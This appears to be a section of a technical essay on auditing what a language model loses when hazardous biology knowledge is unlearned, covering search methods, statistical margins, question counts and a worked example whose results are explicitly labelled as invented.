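In searches like these, the AUC favours trivial differences, because a harmless habit that appears in every answer is easier to detect than a serious failure in a few. After the training on reasoning, for example, the judge could tell the two models' answers about narcissism apart with an AUC of 0.90, but agreement with narcissistic statements had changed by less than 4 percentage points. The main difference was that the trained model analysed each statement step by step.

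Pope and colleagues reduce this problem by telling the describer to avoid themes it has already covered. In one comparison, the instruction lowered the average AUC from 0.755 to 0.702 but made the descriptions slightly more varied. A few useless results are also acceptable when the search can find a loss, because an auditor can discard a harmless difference after a minute's reading. Each description cost about $0.09 in fees for the describer and judge, so a search of 200 topics costs less than $20.

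A more serious weakness is that the results depend on the prompts. Pope and colleagues would have found nothing wrong with the Harry Potter model if they had used only the Persona prompts. The BOLD prompts exposed the damage even though they had nothing to do with the novels, so prompts need not match the target, but they must exercise the damaged ability. Ko and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a generator that writes its own questions instead of relying on a fixed set, though it searches only for outright failures.

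Pope and colleagues also stopped each answer at 112 tokens and gave the models one prompt at a time. A model with a difficulty like E.V.R.'s could answer every prompt sensibly and still be unable to finish a long task. An auditor should therefore search with general prompts, prompts close to the forget set, and some long tasks.

### Discovery first, then confirmation

Any wide search exaggerates the losses it finds. Suppose an auditor asks the original model and an equally good altered model the same 40 questions on each of 50 topics. On one question in ten, only one of the models answers correctly, and each model is equally likely to be the one that does. Their scores on a topic would typically differ by about 5 points. On the worst of the 50 topics, the altered model would appear to have lost about 11 points, but new questions on that topic would show no loss on average.

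Pope and colleagues guard against this by testing each description on prompts the describer has not seen. They point out that a description can pass and still be partly wrong, because it usually combines several differences. The judge might have recognised the Harry Potter model from the blanks alone, and the claim that it also makes more factual errors would then be untested.

The auditor should therefore use the search to find possible losses and a separate test to confirm them. For the Harry Potter model, the auditor would write new questions about religious denominations, all with known answers, and give each one to the original and altered models both as a sentence to complete and as a direct question. If the altered model leaves the sentences blank but answers the direct questions correctly, it still has the knowledge but has become worse at completing sentences. If it gets both wrong,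 it has probably lost the knowledge. The auditor should also give the same questions to a sham-edited model as a control.

Confirming findings on new questions also allows a less strict significance threshold. If a search of 200 topics produces ten findings worth pursuing, the auditor has to correct for only ten tests at the confirmation stage instead of 200, and the Bonferroni threshold rises from 0.00025 to 0.005.

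The same procedure works for a subject that MNEME flags or a complaint from a biology teacher. Once a test confirms a loss, the developer can add that test to the fixed battery for later removals. Shallice and Burgess did something similar when they turned their patients' trouble with daily life into a test that other psychologists could use.

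## A test battery for one unlearning job, worked through

Suppose a developer offers a language model with 8 billion weights that anyone can download. The next version must lose knowledge of how to make pathogens more dangerous but stay useful to clinicians, teachers and vaccine researchers. The developer plans to use RMU, the unlearning method that disturbs activations, and asks an outside auditor to find out what else the model would lose. All results in this example are invented.

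### Writing down the intended loss and its border

The auditor can't call a loss collateral damage until the developer has said what the model is supposed to lose. *RA²* (Ling, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) counts an answer as harmless if it neither conveys the removed knowledge nor helps anyone infer or find it. That rule is too strict for this job, because most of virology would help someone infer some of the removed knowledge. The developer therefore decides to keep anything in a standard medical or undergraduate textbook and asks specialists to judge the rest.

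Two biosecurity specialists separately label 600 sample requests as "lose", "keep" or "unclear". Kale and Harris used similar labels when they chose concepts with both harmful and harmless uses. Their two annotators reached an agreement of 0.81, on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is complete agreement. The auditor can't reuse their test as it is, because it is only in English and leaves out bioterrorism. When the specialists disagree about a request, the developer decides and records why, and the auditor leaves it out of the scores.

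The developer also has to say how much knowledge must go and how to measure it. After Ronchetti unlearned hacking knowledge from Qwen3.5-4B, the model complied with 1.5% of harmful requests, down from 17.9%, but its accuracy on multiple-choice questions about hacking fell only from 49.3% to 48.0%. That might satisfy a developer who wanted refusals, but not one who wanted the knowledge gone. In the invented case, the model must score no more than 30% on four-option questions about hazardous biology, where guessing gives 25%. This requirement also keeps a weak removal from passing the audit just because it changed so little. The specialists hold and run those questions, so the auditor's battery contains only harmless material.

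### Building 40 cells

The auditor first ranks subjects by expected damage. Su and colleagues' full forecast needs the results of 90 unlearning runs, but the auditor can make a rougher one without any, by ranking subjects by how far their average embedding lies from that of the forget set. Predictors that used only such comparisons of averages had rank correlations of 0.35 to 0.60 with the damage to Llama 3.1 8B, depending on the unlearning method, while those that used all 80 measurements reached 0.54 to 0.59. Su and colleagues tried neither version on RMU, so the auditor uses the ranking only to decide where to write extra questions.

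The questions fall into four rings around the target.

| Ring | Example of a question |
|---|---|
| Same vocabulary | How does a car's transmission change gear? |
| Same field | How long is a child with measles contagious? |
| Adjacent fields | How does insulin lower blood sugar? |
| Distant knowledge | Which two rivers meet at Khartoum? |

The same-vocabulary ring is easy to overlook because its questions have nothing to do with pathogens. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) makes it a separate requirement that a model keep its general knowledge when a harmless question happens to contain words from the forget set. RMU can fail this requirement badly. In tests by Ling and colleagues, a model unlearned with RMU scored 56.4% on the general exam MMLU, but only 29.4% when each exam question was preceded by one about hazardous knowledge. The model answered chlorophyll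 when asked which pigment makes plants green, but produced nonsense when the same question followed a preface containing terms such as "biosecurity".

Some of that fall could come from being distracted by a second question. But a model unlearned with Ling and colleagues' own method had nearly the same ordinary MMLU score and still got 43.0% after the hazardous question, so distraction is unlikely to explain all of it. To separate the two effects, the auditor asks every question in this ring twice, once after a neutral preface and once after one about a biosecurity review. Ling and colleagues use a similar paired test.

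Unlearning can also lower a model's accuracy on questions that share only their form with the forgotten ones. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* tested a small Llama model that had to forget the Challenger space shuttle disaster. One harmless question asked how many seconds Usain Bolt took to run 100 metres, which resembles asking how many seconds after liftoff the shuttle broke apart. The original model got 36% of such questions right. After unlearning with five existing methods, scores ranged from 6% to 34%. The auditor therefore includes such questions in the same-vocabulary ring.

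The auditor tests each ring in three formats: a short written answer, multiple choice, and a case problem in which the model has to use a fact without being asked for it. All three are run in English and Spanish, the main languages of the model's users. Only the short-answer format is run in Hindi, to check a language with fewer users.

| Part of the battery | Cells |
|---|---|
| Four rings, three formats, English and Spanish | 24 |
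| Four rings, short answers in Hindi | 4 |
| General skills: arithmetic, coding, translation, summarising, following instructions, answering from a supplied document | 6 |
| Work tasks: two kinds each for clinicians, teachers and vaccine researchers | 6 |

The work tasks include writing a letter to a patient, planning a week of lessons and summarising a vaccine trial. People from each profession grade the answers as pass or fail without knowing which model wrote them. All the other tasks in the battery have known right answers. The auditor gives a model no credit just for being willing to answer. In one of Ronchetti's models, measuring willingness missed a 20-point fall in MMLU accuracy.

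### Why "no significant drop" is not enough

A report of "no significant drop" can mean that the model is undamaged or that the test was too small to show the damage. Suppose 16% of answers change between the original and the unlearned model, at random and equally often in each direction. With $n$ questions, the standard error of the change in score is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{0.16}{n}}$$

With 200 questions, the standard error is 2.8 points, so the 95% interval extends about 5.5 points either way. A model that had lost 5 points would often show no significant drop.

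A very large test has the opposite problem, because even trivial differences become statistically significant. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) gives this warning about its own set of more than 11,000 paired trials. *NOLLI* (2026), a set of puzzles in English and Korean, found significant differences between the two languages for four models, but they were at most 4.8 points, well inside the study's margin of 10.

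The auditor therefore needs a margin, meaning the largest loss that users could accept, and has to fix it before seeing any results. *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* (2026) used a 2-point margin to sort comparisons between models into equivalent, different and inconclusive. For a removal, only losses matter, so the auditor adapts the verdicts:

- Pass: the largest loss consistent with the data is below the margin.
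- Damaged: the smallest loss consistent with the data is above the margin.
- Unresolved: the data allow losses on both sides of the margin.

"Consistent with the data" here means inside the 90% interval. If the true loss equals the margin, the model has a 5% chance of passing anyway.

Developers rarely test their models this way. Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as the original, and none had stated a margin in advance. Singh also collected 1,398 comparisons of older compressed models with their originals, and in 69% of them the test was too small to detect a difference or to rule out one of more than 2 points. The figure was 78% for newer models from a commercial developer, because the differences were smaller and took more questions to resolve.

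### How many questions each cell needs

To rule out a 2-point loss, the auditor could start by making the 95% interval extend no more than 2 points either way:

$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.16}{0.02^2} \approx 1{,}540$$

This is barely enough. With exactly that many questions and that interval, an undamaged model would pass only if its measured change was zero or better, which would happen about half the time. A better plan also sets the chance that an undamaged model passes:

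$$n = \frac{(1.645 + z)^2 \times p_d}{m^2}$$

Here $p_d$ is the share of answers that change and $m$ is the margin. The number 1.645 comes from the 90% interval, and $z$ is 0.84 for an 80% chance of passing and 1.645 for a 95% chance.

| Margin | Questions for an 80% chance | Questions for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 2,470 | 4,330 |
| 3 points | 1,100 | 1,920 |
| 5 points | 400 | 690 |
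| 10 points | 100 | 170 |

Singh uses the 80% version to plan tests that must exclude both gains and losses. Those tests pass closer to 60% of the time, because the result can miss on either side. An auditor who needs to exclude only a loss has an 80% chance of passing.

The number of questions needed depends on how often the two models differ in whether they answer correctly. The difficulty of the questions has no direct effect. In Singh's collection, compression typically changed whether a model was right on 14% of MMLU questions but only 4.8% of questions in GPQA, a harder science exam. Ruling out a 2-point difference therefore took about 2,160 questions for MMLU and 750 for GPQA. The MMLU number would have been about 7,700 if the two models had answered separate sets of questions. Because the share of changed answers varies between tests, the auditor should measure it in a small pilot.

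The formula assumes that the model has lost nothing. If the true loss is 1 point and the margin is 2, the gap between them is only 1 point, and the auditor needs four times as many questions. The formula also assumes independent questions. If the auditor writes five questions about each disease, and the changes in results on questions about the same disease have a correlation of 0.1, the number needed rises by a factor of $1 + 4 \times 0.1 = 1.4$.

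### Setting the margins by harm

If clinicians ask the model 10,000 questions a day about infections, each percentage point of lost accuracy means 100 more wrong answers a day. A wrong answer about who can safely have a live vaccine could hurt a patient before anyone notices, but a teacher can usually correct a mistake in the next lesson. If the model forgets a fact about medieval history, that does these users little harm.

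| Margin | Cells | Questions per cell | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | Same field, short answers and case problems, English and Spanish (4) | 4,330 | 17,320 |
| 3 points | Same-field multiple choice, and all same-vocabulary and adjacent-field cells, in English and Spanish (14) | 1,100 | 15,400 |
| 5 points | Distant knowledge in English and Spanish, everything in Hindi, general skills (16) | 400 | 6,400 |
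| 10 points | Work tasks (6) | 100 | 600 |

The total is 39,720 questions. Many questions can share a fact, so the four rings need only about 6,900 separate facts. A language model can draft the questions, but people who know the subject have to check the answers.

The developer will release the model only if all four cells with a 2-point margin pass and no other cell is damaged. Those four cells get 4,330 questions each because an undamaged model has to pass all four. If it had an 80% chance of passing each cell and the results were independent, it would pass all four only 41% of the time. With a 95% chance per cell, that rises to 81%. Requiring a pass in all 40 cells would block almost every model, including undamaged ones.

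The 10-point margin for work tasks was chosen for a different reason, which is that doctors' and researchers' time is expensive. A loss on these tasks could matter more than a loss in any other cell, so the auditors should state in their report that they based the margin on cost. Otherwise, readers might take a pass to mean that the tasks are safe.

The study of emotion classification found that its 2-point margin was close to the typical gap between the best and worst of three training runs. That comparison helps judge how noisy the results are, but it doesn't show how large a loss users can accept.

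### Why the developer must not see the questions

Unlearning protects whatever the developer puts in the retain set, so questions from that set aren't a fair test of what the model has lost. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* used the method NPO to make a small Llama model forget the Challenger disaster. The model's score on retain questions used in the unlearning rose from 27.7% to 76.5%, while its score on new questions about subjects equally close to the target fell from 36.0% to 20.8%. An auditor who reused the training questions would have reported a large improvement. The size of the gap depends on the method, and one of the other methods tested produced hardly any.

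A public benchmark can mislead in the same way. Ko and colleagues used TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, as the retain set in three of their unlearning runs. With the LLMU method, the model's TruthfulQA score rose from 56.0% to 60.7%, while its score on ARC-Easy, a school science exam, fell from 79.9% to 69.2%.

The developer should still build a good retain set. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* replaced an older retain and forget set with its own, and the average score on unseen retain questions after one form of gradient ascent rose from 23.8% to 45.2%. The original model scored 51.1%. The developer and the auditor should therefore work from the same description of the border but write their questions separately.

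A reworded question may still test a fact the model practised during unlearning, so the auditor reserves some whole topics for testing, as that study did with the subjects farthest from its target. The study also used one AI model to phrase the training questions and another to phrase the test questions, so that the tested model could not do well just by getting used to a style.

Before the unlearning begins, the auditor publishes a cryptographic hash of the question file, a short code that would change if anyone altered the file. The developer receives scores for each cell and a description of any failure, but not the questions. This conflicts with Singh's advice to release the result for every question so that others can check the analysis. The auditor can publish which questions each model got right, identified only by number, and release the questions after retiring them.

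### The baseline and the control runs

The auditor runs the original model twice to see how many answers change without any change to the model. They then keep the scoring program, prompts and answer-length limit fixed for the rest of the audit.

At UCSF, the surgical team drops pictures that a patient can't name reliably before the operation. If an auditor similarly dropped every question that the original model got wrong, the test could show a loss where none exists. Suppose the original scores 60%. After the removal, 8% of all answers change at random from right to wrong and another 8% from wrong to right, so the overall score is still 60%. On just the questions that the original got right, the unlearned model misses 8 out of every 60 and appears to have lost 13 points. To remove questions that are far too hard, the auditor can use a different model of similar ability to identify them.

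The developer runs the real removal three times with different random seeds. As controls, it makes five sham edits on unrelated subjects and adjusts each one to cause about as much forgetting as the real removal.

The developer has to name the run it will release before the auditor reports any scores. If three runs were equally good and the developer chose the one with the best score in a 4,330-question cell, chance alone would make that run look about half a point better than it was, which is a quarter of the 2-point margin. If the developer wants to choose by score, the auditor has to test the chosen run on new questions.

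Like the original model, the new one will be available in a compressed form that stores each weight in 4 bits. The auditor therefore needs the exact compressed file users will download. Many compression methods use a small sample of text to decide how to round the weights. Singh compressed Llama 3.1 8B five times with one popular method, GPTQ, changing only the sample texts. The five copies' MMLU scores spanned 4.0 points, twice the margin for the most important cells here. In five of eight comparisons between GPTQ and another method, a new sample changed which method performed better.

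The auditor tests 11 versions: the original with and without compression, three real removals, five shams, and the compressed version for release. They produce about 430,000 short answers, not counting the repeated baseline and the second prefaces. To save the graders' time, the auditor runs the work tasks on only the two compressed versions, which gives 1,200 answers to grade by hand.

### Looking for surprises

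After the battery, the auditor runs the automatic search that Pope and colleagues developed, using general questions, harmless biology and some long tasks as prompts. Suppose 12 descriptions of how the two models differ pass its blind test. The auditor sets aside seven that concern style, such as shorter introductions. The other five suggest a loss, so the auditor writes 400 new questions with known answers for each one, and applies a stricter threshold because there are five tests. The results confirm only one of the five losses. The model has become much worse at answering questions about making yoghurt, bread and other fermented food at home. This may be because the forget set often mentioned growing cultures, but the audit can't establish the cause.

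### The report

The table compares the compressed release version with the compressed original, using some of the invented results. The sham column shows the largest loss among the five control runs.

| Cell | Questions | Original | Unlearned | Loss in points (90% interval) | Largest sham loss | Margin | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same field, English, short answers | 4,330 | 78.0% | 77.1% | 0.9 (0.0 to 1.8) | 0.8 | 2 | Pass |
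| Same field, English, case problems | 4,330 | 64.0% | 63.2% | 0.8 (−0.2 to 1.8) | 0.9 | 2 | Pass |
| Same field, Spanish, short answers | 4,330 | 70.5% | 66.4% | 4.1 (3.1 to 5.1) | 1.1 | 2 | Damaged |
| Same field, Spanish, case problems | 4,330 | 55.0% | 52.7% | 2.3 (1.2 to 3.4) | 1.0 | 2 | Unresolved |
| Same vocabulary, English, short answers | 1,100 | 84.0% | 83.2% | 0.8 (−0.9 to 2.5) | 0.9 | 3 | Pass |
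| Adjacent fields, English, short answers | 1,100 | 71.0% | 70.6% | 0.4 (−1.4 to 2.2) | 0.7 | 3 | Pass |
| Distant knowledge, English, short answers | 400 | 66.0% | 64.5% | 1.5 (−1.7 to 4.7) | 1.8 | 5 | Pass |
| Same field, Hindi, short answers | 400 | 58.0% | 55.0% | 3.0 (−0.7 to 6.7) | 1.5 | 5 | Unresolved |
| Letters to patients, English | 100 | 81% | 79% | 2 (−4.6 to 8.6) | Not run | 10 | Pass |
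| Home fermentation, found by the search | 400 | 72.0% | 61.0% | 11.0 (7.5 to 14.5) | 1.8 | 5 | Damaged |

The removal itself worked. On the specialists' questions about hazardous biology, the model's score fell from 62% to 28%, below the limit of 30%.

The Hindi result shows why the margin matters. The 3-point drop is not statistically significant, so an auditor who looked only for significant drops would have listed Hindi as undamaged. But the interval includes losses of up to 6.7 points, so the auditor can't rule out a 5-point loss.

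Readers may disagree with the margins, so the upper end of each interval, which is the tightest margin at which the cell would have passed, is as useful as the verdict. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* reports its results this way instead of choosing a margin. Someone who considers a 1-point loss in English clinical answers unacceptable can see that this audit did not rule one out.

### The decision

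The developer doesn't release this version because two of the four most important cells did not pass and the search found another damaged area. No sham lowered the Spanish short-answer score by more than 1.1 points, so most of the 4.1-point loss probably comes from removing this particular knowledge. A gentler general setting might help, but protecting the affected subjects is more promising.

The developer adds Spanish texts on infectious disease and texts on food fermentation to the retain set, then starts again from the original model. The auditor writes new questions for the damaged cells and the unresolved Spanish cell, because the developer now knows what those cells cover. The auditor also has to rerun the whole battery, because the repairs that Ko and colleagues tried sometimes made other answers worse.

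The unresolved Hindi cell needs more questions. If the true loss is 3 points, ruling out a 5-point loss with 80% probability would take about 3,090 questions, because 20% of the answers in that cell changed. The auditor can't keep adding questions until the cell passes, since each extra look at the results gives it another chance to pass by luck. One solution is to plan a single extension from the start and allow a 2.5% risk of a false pass at each of the two looks. If nobody can write that many good questions in Hindi, the developer can still release a later version that passes elsewhere, but must document that the audit did not rule out a 5-point loss in Hindi.

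### What the auditor can do that a surgeon cannot

In the invented case, the developer made nine copies of the same model, damaged eight in different ways, and could discard any that did badly. A surgeon has one patient and one chance to operate, and cannot remove healthy brain tissue as a control to find out how much harm the procedure does by itself. Surgeons have to compare patients instead, who differ in age, disease and education.

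The auditor can also ask far more questions than a hospital can. The São Paulo hospital's protocol has 50 items because patients are ill and have to finish it in under half an hour. A model can answer 40,000 questions without tiring, and the auditor can give the original model the same test months later.

Once an open model is released, the developer can no longer undo a removal. It can take the file off its website, but people who have downloaded the model can keep using and sharing it. Many will also compress or fine-tune it in ways the auditor never tested. The developer can reduce this risk by supplying an audited compressed version and publishing a small set of retired test questions that downloaders can run on their own copies.

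The auditor has no population norms to use, because none exist for 8-billion-weight models. A psychologist, by contrast, can compare a patient's word recall with that of healthy people of the same age, and decades of research connect such scores with how patients manage at home. The model's 66.4% in Spanish is hard to interpret without the original model's 70.5%, and no evidence shows how many patients a loss of 4.1 points would harm. The margins therefore rest on the developer's judgement, so the developer should write down the reasoning and ask clinicians to challenge it.

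The auditor also lacks a patient who notices the loss. People who have had brain surgery, or their families, often report trouble recalling names even when the patient passes a standard test. A model that has lost knowledge may give a wrong answer in the same confident tone as before. Its users usually see only that answer and can't tell that the previous version would have got it right.

Before release, the developer can partly make up for this by having clinicians ask their own questions and showing them both models' answers, unlabeled and in random order. After release, it can keep the original model and rerun the question behind each complaint on both models. If the original gives the same wrong answer, the removal probably did not cause it. If only the new model is wrong, the auditor has a reason to write new questions on that subject.
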